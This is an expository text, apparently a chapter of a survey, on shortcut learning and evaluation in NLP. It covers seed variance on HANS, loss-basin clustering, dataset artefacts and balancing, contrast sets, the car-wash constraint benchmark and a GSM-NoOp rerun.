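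The removal experiment doesn't depend on which count is right. Removing 6.4% of MNLI takes out about 25,000 pairs, most of which overlap only partially. The continuing fall in accuracy suggests that models also learn from these partial matches, which a count of complete matches leaves out.

### One hundred runs of the same training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times to measure the effect of chance. Every run started from the same pre-trained network and used the same data, and only the order of the examples and the starting values of the small final layer changed.

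On ordinary MNLI examples, the 100 models were nearly interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. On HANS they differed enormously. The table compares the 100 runs with the single BERT model in the original HANS paper:

| Non-entailed pair | Single model | Lowest of 100 | Mean of 100 | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
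| "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager" | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The doctor resigned" | 49% | 14% | 41% | 70% |
| "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker" | 22% | 2% | 17% | 42% |
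| "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The first row shows that a single run can be misleading. The original model's complete failure seemed to be a general property of BERT trained on MNLI, but the same procedure also produced models that were right up to 66.2% of the time. MNLI scores don't reflect this difference, so choosing the run with the best MNLI score would not reliably avoid the problem.

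But chance doesn't explain the last two rows. No run scored above 4% on passives, above 3% on the clause outside "if", or above 5% on three of HANS's other non-entailed constructions. Because all 100 runs failed on these, the cause must be something they share, such as the training data, the pre-trained network or the training method. All 100 models also mislabelled the same 526 of MNLI's 9,815 development examples. Some of these have doubtful labels, but others have high word overlap, which fits the overlap explanation.

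A failure by one trained model matters to anyone who uses that model, but a claim about an architecture, a dataset or a training method needs repeated runs. For subject-object swaps, the standard deviation across runs was 17 percentage points. If two methods are equally good on average and each is run five times, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is 17 × √(2/5), or about 11 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 11 points about a third of the time.

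Variation between runs weakens some of the comparisons in the original HANS paper. SPINN's two-point lead over BERT on non-entailed subsequences is weak evidence of a real difference, because BERT's own runs ranged from 1% to 14%. SPINN also led ESIM by ten points on non-entailed constituents, but without repeated runs of both networks it is hard to know whether SPINN's use of parse trees explains the lead.

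The 100-run study probably understates the role of chance, since it did not repeat the pre-training. It also concerns a network from 2018, and today's models may not vary by the same amount on such sentences. Chance still affects ordinary scores. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 (a standard deviation of about 4 points) across five fine-tuning runs on RTE, a small NLI dataset. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item test (±3.4 points).

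A prompted model needs no fine-tuning, but its answers can still vary if it picks words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 repeated tests of the same models, with the most variation on mathematics tests of only 30 or 40 questions. Researchers can average out this variation by testing the same model repeatedly, but that doesn't average out the effects of chance in training, because a model that has learned the wrong rule will keep using it.

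### Do the runs learn different solutions?

The 100 models could differ in degree, or they could have settled on different ways of doing the task. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined the loss surface to find out which. Each setting of a network's weights has a loss, which we can picture as the height of a point on a landscape. Training moves downhill, and different runs may end up in different valleys, or basins.

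To check whether two models share a basin, Juneja and colleagues mixed their weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary MNLI examples. If A and B are the two sets of weights and α is the share of A, the height of the barrier between them is the largest value of:

L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)]

L is the loss. The first term is the loss of the mixed network, and the bracket is the loss we would expect if it changed linearly from one model to the other. A large positive value means that a barrier of higher loss lies between the two models. The researchers used the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models as the distance between them, then grouped the models by these distances.

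The models fell into two clusters. The smaller had 12 models, which averaged 9.6% accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, while the other 88 averaged 30.1%. Models with good HANS scores could be mixed with one another without much loss, and so could models with bad scores, but there was a barrier between the two kinds. The clustering didn't use any HANS examples.

Juneja and colleagues call the larger group the generalising cluster, but its average of 30.1% is still below chance. Models in the smaller cluster also tended to do better on the constituent pairs. The researchers therefore interpret the split as a difference in heuristics. In their view, models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one use some sentence structure, which makes them prone to the constituent heuristic.

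Cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in lexical overlap scores, based on the published averages and standard deviations. Most of the rest is variation within the large cluster. The two clusters also differ slightly in ordinary accuracy, 84.4% against 83.9%, so overall quality may play some part. RoBERTa, which did better on these pairs, showed no clear clusters.

More training may move some models out of the worse basin. When Juneja and colleagues tracked models trained on a paraphrase dataset, those near the boundary sometimes moved to the better cluster, but those near the centre of the worse cluster became more firmly settled there. This training lasted only three passes through the data, so the result doesn't rule out the later improvement that Tu and colleagues saw with longer training.

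Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference within the network. They took the 10 best and 10 worst of the 100 models on lexical overlap and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. MNLI accuracy barely fell when the join came early in the network. When more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first model, accuracy fell clearly if one model was good and the other bad, but not if both were good or both were bad. The models therefore seem to build similar features at first and use them differently near the end.

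### Heuristics as part of the right solution

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied the inner workings of a single fine-tuned BERT by removing some of its attention heads, the components that let the network combine information from different words. A search program chose which heads to remove while keeping the remaining network's answers as close as possible to the original's. The researchers ran the search 12 times with different random choices.

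Smaller networks made by removing half of the full network's components stayed within about 3 points of its accuracy on MNLI, but their accuracy on clauses under "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, they still scored around 75% on ordinary examples, but nearly all of them failed almost completely on the HANS pairs. So parts of one trained network can differ as much as separate training runs do.

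Bhaskar and colleagues found that the same nine heads, which they call the heuristic core, appeared in every smaller network, whether or not that network could handle HANS. Four of the nine mainly connect words that occur in both sentences, as a program that measures word overlap would. The finding suggests that the original network does not contain a heuristic part and a separate, better part that compete.

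If these heads simply caused the overlap heuristic, removing them should improve HANS scores. Removing three of them did the opposite:

| | MNLI | Subject-object swap |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Three core heads removed | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the rest of the network builds on the simple features these heads compute. This makes sense, because a network must match each word with its copy in the other sentence before it can detect that the doctor and the lawyer have changed places. They also found that as the full model's HANS performance improved during training, more components were needed to match it, while the number needed for MNLI stayed about the same. The better solution thus seems to extend the heuristic, so removing the heuristic would not repair the model.

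The same pattern appeared in RoBERTa and, with some differences, in GPT-2. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may work differently, so we can't infer from these findings how current large models handle the same sentences.

### Can looking inside replace testing?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining how a model reaches its answers should be part of evaluating it, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. NLI is one of its main examples. Researchers spent years finding the shortcuts models use in NLI by guessing at a weakness and then building a test for it. A good enough interpretation method could find a shortcut without a prior guess and measure how much the model uses it.

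One proposal is that a claim about how a model works must meet three conditions. It must be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, so that the same explanation holds across runs and on new kinds of input. And it must predict failures that nobody has yet observed. According to the same proposal, none of four common families of methods currently meets all three conditions, and attention maps, which show which words a network connects, meet none of them.

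By these standards, the evidence for a heuristic core comes more from removing the heads than from looking at which words they connect. Removal could have raised the HANS scores, but it lowered them. The loss-surface study comes closest to prediction, since researchers could use its clusters to identify BERT models likely to fail on HANS from ordinary MNLI examples alone. But the clusters did not appear in RoBERTa, and researchers still needed HANS to learn what the difference between them meant.

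## When does a correlation count as an artefact?

The word "amazing" occurs more often in favourable film reviews than in unfavourable ones, so a model that sorts reviews by sentiment will learn to treat it as a sign of praise. It is hard to say whether this is a mistake. The word does express praise, which makes it a better clue than "sleeping" is in SNLI. But it is misleading in "The trailer was amazing, the film wasn't", which any careful reader would recognise as unfavourable.

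Researchers disagree about when a correlation counts as an artefact. Their views determine which correlations they try to remove from training data and which errors they attribute to shallow heuristics.

### The strict answer

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, accept the use of "amazing" if the goal is only to sort film reviews accurately. If the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment, they want the correlation gone. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means:

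p(y = 1 | feature i) = 0.5 for every feature i

The paper's central claim is that in language understanding tasks, all the information about the label lies in how the features combine, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, whether the word is "cat" or "amazing". A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can occur in a negation, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark, and would not judge a review by that word alone.

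Real film reviews don't meet this condition, which describes what a good test of understanding should look like, not what people write. Gardner and colleagues mostly treat individual words as the features, but they admit that what counts as a single feature is somewhat arbitrary.

### How a slight preference biases a dataset

The paper explains how datasets depart from the ideal by modelling a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source. Whenever an example has feature i and label 0, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws again. For example, a writer who finds "amazing" odd in a negative review and rejects a fifth of such reviews has r = 0.2. The outcome resembles that of many real biases, although nobody literally writes datasets this way.

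Half of the examples with the feature have label 1, and the writer keeps all of them. The other half have label 0, and the writer keeps a share 1 − r of those. Drawing again changes how common the feature is, but not the ratio between its two labels. So in the finished dataset:

p(y = 1 | feature i) = 0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)] = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 when r = 0, 1/1.8 (about 0.556) when r = 0.2, and 1 when r = 1.

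To detect such a bias, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistic. If n examples contain the feature and a share p of them have label 1, then:

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation in unbiased data. For a share of 0.556, z is about 1.1 when n = 100 and about 11.1 when n = 10,000. In unbiased data, z would reach 1.1 by chance about 13% of the time and would almost never reach 11.1.

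The bias is the same size in both cases. Only the random variation around it shrinks, since its variance is p(1 − p)/n, which for this model equals (1 − r)/[(2 − r)²n]. (The paper squares the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)², apparently by mistake, but its argument doesn't depend on this.) Collecting more examples in the same way therefore leaves the bias in place, makes it detectable, and gives a model a more dependable clue to learn from.

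As a dataset grows, more words fail the test, but the individual biases stay the same size. The paper's abstract puts this loosely when it describes datasets as deviating more from competency problems as they grow, and *UNMASK* cites the result as showing that biases become more pronounced with scale. Hiring more writers helps if their preferences differ and cancel out, but not if they share a preference, for example because they all read the same instructions.

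### What the test finds in SNLI

SNLI has three labels, so the neutral value is 1/3 instead of 1/2. Gardner and colleagues calculated z for every word and set a strict threshold because they were testing about 28,000 words at once. A very large number of words exceeded it.

Many of these words would not stand out in a ranking by mutual information, which depends mainly on how unevenly a word's labels are distributed. "Nobody" is extreme by any measure. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) count 2,368 training pairs with the word that are contradictions and 13 that are not. But the two highest values of z for the neutral label belong to "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment belongs to "there". These are common words that occur only slightly more often with one label than with the others. A word that occurs 100,000 times and goes with one label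 in 36% of cases has a z of about 18, though knowing that the word is present would hardly help anyone guess the label.

The tilts make sense because workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose, which "to" and "for" often introduce. Still, a high z shows only that a bias is real. In a large enough dataset, nearly every word will have a high z, so researchers can't use the test to determine which biases matter.

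To find out whether models pick up these tilts, Gardner and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model a single word as the premise with an empty hypothesis, then the reverse, and averaged the probability it gave to a label. For each label they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest:

| Training data | Label | Extra probability for high-z words |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | 14.7 points |
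| SNLI | Contradiction | 12.5 points |
| SNLI | Neutral | 7.9 points |
| RTE | Entailment | 2.2 points |

RTE has about a hundredth as much training data as SNLI, which probably explains its smaller effect. The experiment shows that the models learned the correlations between words and labels, but not that they rely on them when given two full sentences. When the input is only one word, it is reasonable to guess the label that usually accompanies it.

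Serrano and colleagues used whole examples instead. Among SNLI test pairs containing any of the words with the highest z, they compared pairs that have the word's usual label with pairs that don't. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large models were more accurate on pairs with the usual label (p < 10⁻²²). This is better evidence, although the unusual pairs may also be harder or less well labelled. For example, "favorite" nearly always makes a hypothesis neutral because you can't tell anyone's preferences from a photo caption, so a pair where it goes with another label may be a poor example.

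### When small edits remove a bias

One common remedy is to have people make small changes to existing examples and label the results. Gardner and colleagues work out when this removes the bias of a feature. Among the edited examples that contain "amazing", let e be the share in which the editor added the word, and s the share in which the edit changed the label. Their result can be rearranged as:

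remaining bias = [1/(2 − r) − 0.5] × (1 − e) × (1 − 2s)

The term in square brackets is the original bias. The product is zero in only three cases. If r = 0, there was no bias before editing. If e = 1 for every feature, every word in an edited text must be new, which isn't practical. That leaves s = 0.5, where edits change the label half the time. The old label then doesn't help predict the new one, so a word's link to the old label is lost.

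Changing the label too often is as bad as changing it too rarely. With r = 0.2 and the word itself left alone (e = 0), the share of "amazing" examples that are positive falls from 0.556 to 0.528 if a quarter of the edits change the label, and to 0.444 if all of them do, which is the same bias in reverse. Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments all change the label, so they are balanced only in combination with the originals.

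The formula assumes that the features, the edits and the label changes are independent. The paper acknowledges that human editors can't achieve this, and offers the result as a guideline. It recommends changing the label about half the time, whichever words are being edited, and continuing to test the data.

Two existing contrast sets, which are sets of edited examples, illustrate this. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a paragraph, the median word had an s of 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions showed a detectable bias. Hand-edited sets are usually small, though, and on a small set the test detects only strong biases. In IMDb, a dataset of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the words were about as biased afterwards as before. The formula predicts a reversal for words that the editors left in place. The difference probably arises because editors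 turn bad reviews into good ones by adding words like "amazing", which then appear with the positive label.

### The case against balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that removing every spurious correlation is impossible, and that researchers shouldn't want to. They start with a training set of four reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
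| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Every word occurs once with each label, so this is a competency problem. A model can still classify all four phrases correctly by memorising them. It will then label "not very good" as positive, because that phrase contains "very good", and it will have no basis for labelling "good" alone.

Balancing pairs of words too may remove what a model has to learn. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input is informative alone, but together they determine the label. Balancing the pairs means adding a copy of each example with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. More generally, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the information in a dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would be useful.

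This argument shows that a dataset can meet the strict definition and still be solvable by a shortcut. It doesn't refute the definition, which requires only that single features be uninformative and under which models are expected to learn from combinations of features.

Serrano and colleagues gave each SNLI training pair a weight, chosen to make the labels as even as possible for each of 3,866 words. The average gap from an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040 for these words, but rose from 0.059 to 0.122 for a random sample of 200 two-word phrases. Models trained on the reweighted data were still clearly more accurate on pairs with the usual labels. On MNLI the method failed even for single words, raising the gap from 0.022 to 0.084.

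They conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in models. That seems a little too pessimistic for SNLI, where the reweighting had removed less than a third of the single-word bias. Partial balancing can also help. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) used z to filter both SNLI and a large set of machine-written pairs. Training BERT on the result raised its score from 80.3% to 82.8% on SNLI's hard pairs, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but lowered it from 90.5% to 88.1% on the ordinary test. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations, but object to it as a complete solution.

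Their other objection is that balancing removes useful knowledge. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill the gap with the most likely assumption. Asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was, a person would have said Joe Biden, unless the conversation was about the television series *The West Wing*. Similarly, a reader who finds "amazing" in an otherwise unclear review should lean towards reading it as positive. A model trained on balanced data, where the word appears equally often in good and bad reviews, would have less reason to do so.

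How much knowledge would be lost depends on how far the balancing goes. If only single words are balanced, the one-word review "Amazing!" can still be positive every time, as long as enough negative reviews contain the word in other contexts. A model could then learn what the word means on its own. It would no longer predict praise from the word when the rest of the text is ambiguous, but under the strict view that prediction is the problem.

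It also matters how confident a correlation makes a model. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, and three explanation methods all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the most influential words. As they acknowledge, one sentence doesn't show how common this is, but a sensible default prediction would have been far less confident. They suggest letting models abstain or ask for more information, and training them on more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that they learn that "not amazing" is negative without having to unlearn the link between "amazing" and praise.

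### Would changing the word change the answer?

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, thinks the strict definition mixes up two kinds of correlation. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that in "The pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. The sentence stays positive if we replace "pizza" with "movie", but not if we replace "amazing" with "greasy". It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as criticism.

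A feature is uninformative if knowing it doesn't help predict the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the right answer. Eisenstein shows that neither property implies the other, using a toy grammar in which reviews are about pizza or sushi and a number α sets how far opinion favours pizza. If α = 0.2, 60% of pizza reviews are positive, so "pizza" is informative. But swapping pizza for sushi never changes a review's sentiment, so the label is invariant to it.

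For the opposite case, imagine that reviewers write these four sentences equally often:

| Praise | Complaint |
|---|---|
| The pizza was amazing | The pizza was disappointing |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | The pizza wasn't amazing |

No single word in the table helps predict the label, yet changing "amazing" to "disappointing", or "was" to "wasn't", always reverses it. The table also shows how much the strict definition requires. "Amazing" becomes uninformative only if people write "wasn't amazing" as often as "was amazing". They don't, but that is hardly a bias in any ordinary sense.

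Eisenstein would therefore concentrate on features that are informative even though the label is invariant to them. In film reviews, that excludes "amazing" but could include the name "Spielberg", which Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give as an example of a word that correlates with praise without expressing it. No statistic on the dataset alone can separate the two words, because doing so requires knowing that a director's name doesn't decide whether a review is favourable.

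*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) adds a distinction between necessary and sufficient features. A feature is necessary to the extent that replacing it would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it would produce the label. "Spielberg" is neither. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, so a model should use it together with the rest of the sentence. "Amazing" is similar in a short review, but in a long one it may not even be necessary, because the other sentences determine the label.

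These causal tests work well for "amazing", but they are too lenient on some of the artefacts that started this research. In SNLI, changing "sleeping" often changes the correct label, and adding it to a hypothesis often creates a contradiction. The word therefore looks fairly legitimate by either test, but a model that answers "contradiction" on seeing it, without checking the premise, isn't doing NLI. Eisenstein acknowledges a related problem: neither uninformativeness nor invariance gives a reason to treat the negation "wasn't" differently from "amazing".

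### What turns on the choice

Under all of these accounts, a model makes an error when it labels "not amazing" as praise. The accounts differ on what a test should change and what a repair should remove.

A fair test for "Spielberg" changes the name and checks that the answer stays the same. That test would be wrong for "amazing", because changing the word often should change the answer. A test for "amazing" has to keep the word and change its surroundings. HANS similarly keeps the word overlap complete and varies the grammar.

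A repair that suits one kind of feature can damage a model's handling of the other. Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap with an artificial clue, two exclamation marks that they added mostly to neutral MNLI pairs. Erasing the exclamation marks from a model's internal representation did little harm, but erasing word overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the minority pairs that the repair was supposed to help, such as those with high overlap and no entailment. This fits Bhaskar and colleagues' conclusion that the better solution builds on simple features such as word matching.

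Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, address the disagreement by estimating τ, the average effect of a feature on the true label. They then train the model so that the feature has the same effect on its predictions. Their example is a rating such as "8/10" in the text of a film review, which is misleading when the rest of the review is damning but helpful when the rest is unclear. Setting τ to zero gives the strict treatment, in which the feature has no effect on predictions, while a positive τ lets the model use the feature in proportion to its effect on the label. On film reviews and toxic comments, the method improved both overall accuracy and accuracy on examples that break the correlation. However, τ is hard to estimate for a word like "amazing", because few otherwise negative reviews contain it.

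*UNMASK* shows how human judgement about a task can enter an automatic method unnoticed. The method starts by prompting a language model for patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, so the model's output determines which patterns could count as spurious. It then checks whether a classifier uses each pattern by removing the pattern while keeping the meaning. BERT used nine of ten such patterns from MNLI, and RoBERTa used six. On film reviews, the method found none that the classifier used. That is reassuring about the patterns tested, but it doesn't settle whether relying on the word "amazing" is acceptable.

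Researchers seldom state which standard they are applying. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 4% defined "spurious" in causal terms. The most common objection to a correlation, in 44% of the papers, was that it wouldn't hold on new data, and 36% objected that it was irrelevant to the task. Papers that appeal to new data rarely specify which data they mean. This matters for "amazing", because the word predicts sentiment well in other film reviews but poorly in a collection of sarcastic remarks.

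## How can an adversarial test itself mislead?

If the same heuristic gives the wrong answer on every item in a test, a model with the opposite bias will pass. HANS guards against this by including equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs, but Glockner and colleagues' one-word edits are mostly contradictions. Tests can also mislead when their official answers are doubtful, when people and models took them under different conditions, or when researchers chose the items by looking at one model's mistakes.

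### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a general remedy for one-sided tests. A dataset's designers make small edits to examples from its test set, usually ones that change the right answer. The edited versions of an example form its contrast set. One example pairs two photos with the true statement that two similarly-colored chow dogs in similar poses are face to face. Changing "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three" or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes it false. The versions share most of their words, so a model can't get them all right from those words alone.

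The formal definition of a contrast set uses a distance d between inputs. The correct "local decision boundary" around an original input x is the set of all inputs x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, for some small ε, together with their correct answers. A contrast set is any sample from that set. In practice, Gardner and colleagues let experts judge what counts as a small edit, because they found this more useful than any formal measure of distance between sentences. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them took about 17 to 50 hours of work.

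The main score is consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. With two possible answers and one edit per original, a model that always gives the same answer gets half of the individual items right but none of the pairs. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. These are six of the results:

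| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review favourable? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
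| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row shows what consistency adds to an ordinary score. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A parser that ignored the words after "with" would attach the phrase to the same word both times and get exactly one version right. If the two accuracy figures refer to the same 150 pairs, the tested parser got exactly one version right in about 76% of them (64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3). The same parser scores 95.7% on a standard collection of newspaper sentences, where such phrases make up only a small part of what is scored.

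Consistency scores, which measure the share of sets a model gets entirely right, are hard to compare across datasets because some sets contain more edits than others. BoolQ has nearly five edits per original, so the model's 59.0% is a better result than the same score on a dataset with fewer edits. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got only about 17% of the sets entirely right, so they must have been concentrated in certain sets.

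The kind of edit that lowers a model's score most can reveal the heuristic it uses. In DROP, questions about which of two events came first usually followed the order of the paragraph. The model's F1 was 47.3 on questions where Gardner and colleagues changed the order of events, and 67.5 on questions where they added a reasoning step. An extra step should make a question harder for anyone, but a changed order should hardly affect a careful reader, so the model was probably relying on the order of the text.

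A contrast set can reveal a failure, but it can't prove that a model has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that ordinary test sets and challenge sets share it.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread online because language models kept getting it wrong. Someone wants their car washed, the car wash is 50 or 100 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Most models' answer was to walk, which would leave the car at home.

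A set of such questions is one-sided because each has an obvious cue, such as a short distance, that favours an easy action, and an unstated constraint, such as the need to bring the car, that rules it out. A model that always recommends the more cautious action will answer every question correctly without taking the constraint into account.

CORE-100, a benchmark from July 2026, therefore pairs each of its 100 questions with a version in which a small edit removes the constraint. For example, in a looser pair from a 500-prompt set by the same researchers, one version has a person who wants their car washed before a road trip, and in the other they want to collect a gift card from the car wash's counter, which they can do on foot. The paired versions in CORE-100 are much closer and never differ in length by more than two words. Human raters preferred a different action in each version.

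The researchers call the action that the constraint demands, such as driving, the constraint-heavy action. They measure a model's selectivity as:

S = p(constraint-heavy action when the constraint applies) − p(constraint-heavy action when it does not)

A model that always outputs "drive" has S = 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always outputs "walk" has S = 0 − 0 = 0. A model that changes its answer every time it should has S = 1.

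Claude Opus 4.6 shows the difference this makes. When the constraint applied, it chose the constraint-heavy action in every trial, the best result of the ten models. When the edit had removed the constraint, it still chose that action in 18.4% of trials. Its selectivity was therefore 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816, which put it fourth:

| Model | Constraint-heavy action when the constraint applies | The same action when it does not | S |
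|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |

The first four models are close together, and 100 pairs are too few to be confident of their exact order. The more reliable finding is that all ten models applied constraints that weren't there, which a test without the edited versions would have missed.

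Selectivity gives both kinds of error the same weight, although one may have worse consequences. Driving 100 metres to collect a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas someone who walks to have their car washed has to go home to fetch it. A bias towards recommending driving may therefore be sensible in an adviser, but it is not evidence that a model has detected that the car must be at the car wash.

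Some models also still make the original mistake. In 16 of the scenarios, something has to be present at the destination, as with the car wash. On these, GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 47% of trials and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in every trial.

A separate experiment suggests how the two errors can coexist. The researchers varied the distance in the question and compared the probabilities that seven open-weight models gave to "walk" and "drive", without letting them write out any reasoning. Qwen3-32B began to prefer driving at 2 km for the car wash and at 5 km for a trip to buy coffee. The need to bring the car made driving more likely, but distance influenced the choice more. Only GPT-OSS-120B preferred to drive to the car wash even from 10 metres away.

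Paired scoring also changes how attempted repairs should be judged. One instruction told models to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed. On the 500-prompt set, it raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. But the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions where the constraint applied, which the instruction was meant to help with. The overall gain came from questions without the constraint. On CORE-100, a different instruction told models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was missing. It barely affected DeepSeek R1's answers when the constraint applied, but it raised the share of constraint-heavy answers from about 12% to 43% when the constraint didn't apply.

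Grading can also bias the results. When GPT-5.4 graded answers using notes that described each scenario's original constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited questions as wrong, because the notes led it to enforce a constraint that the edit had removed. It made no such errors when given only the question, the right answer and the response.

### Remarks that might matter

Paired scoring works only if each version has a clear right answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on altered problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. One part, GSM-NoOp, adds remarks that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama3-8B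 and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Accuracy fell for every model, in one case by over 65%. Solved examples in the prompt did little to help most of the models, even when they were eight versions of the same problem without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models don't really reason and probably imitate solution steps from their training data. For example, it is often correct to subtract a number that comes after "but".

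This conclusion depends on the remarks being irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 rerun that checked this. The original GSM-NoOp problems were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 1,000 problems, 945 of which were usable. GPT-5.5 then classified each remark as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and only 117 were classified as irrelevant.

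In one remark that passed, Luis took three unpaid days off in February, but the problem asks about a later total. In one that failed, three of Qasim's baskets turned out on review to be worth two points instead of three. A solver who adjusted Qasim's score would be doing what the text suggests, but would be marked wrong under the official answer.

With all 945 remarks, the rerun found almost the same drop as the original paper, in which GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. With only the 117 remarks that passed the audit, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

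The comparison reflects differences between the remarks more than differences between the models, although the post treats the result partly as progress since 2024. The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out, and even that model had almost no trouble with the audited remarks. The newer models apparently still lost accuracy on the unaudited ones.

The audit also has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the remarks, while a second auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, kept 36%. Their agreement was low (κ = 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the drop was indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection. A sample of 117 is also too small to rule out a drop of a few points.

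A more serious concern is that the audit may have removed misleading remarks along with ambiguous ones. If GPT-5.5 rates a remark as clearly irrelevant, other language models will probably not be misled by it either. According to the post, someone who mentions unusually small fruit in the kiwi problem probably wants it left out of the count. That may explain why a model subtracts the small kiwis, but they are still kiwis, and most careful readers would surely answer 190. A strict audit could reject remarks like this one, which are misleading but not unclear.

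The best remedy is to have people solve the altered problems without knowing the intended answers, much as Jia and Liang did with their distractors. Researchers could then keep all the remarks that people correctly ignore, even the tempting ones.

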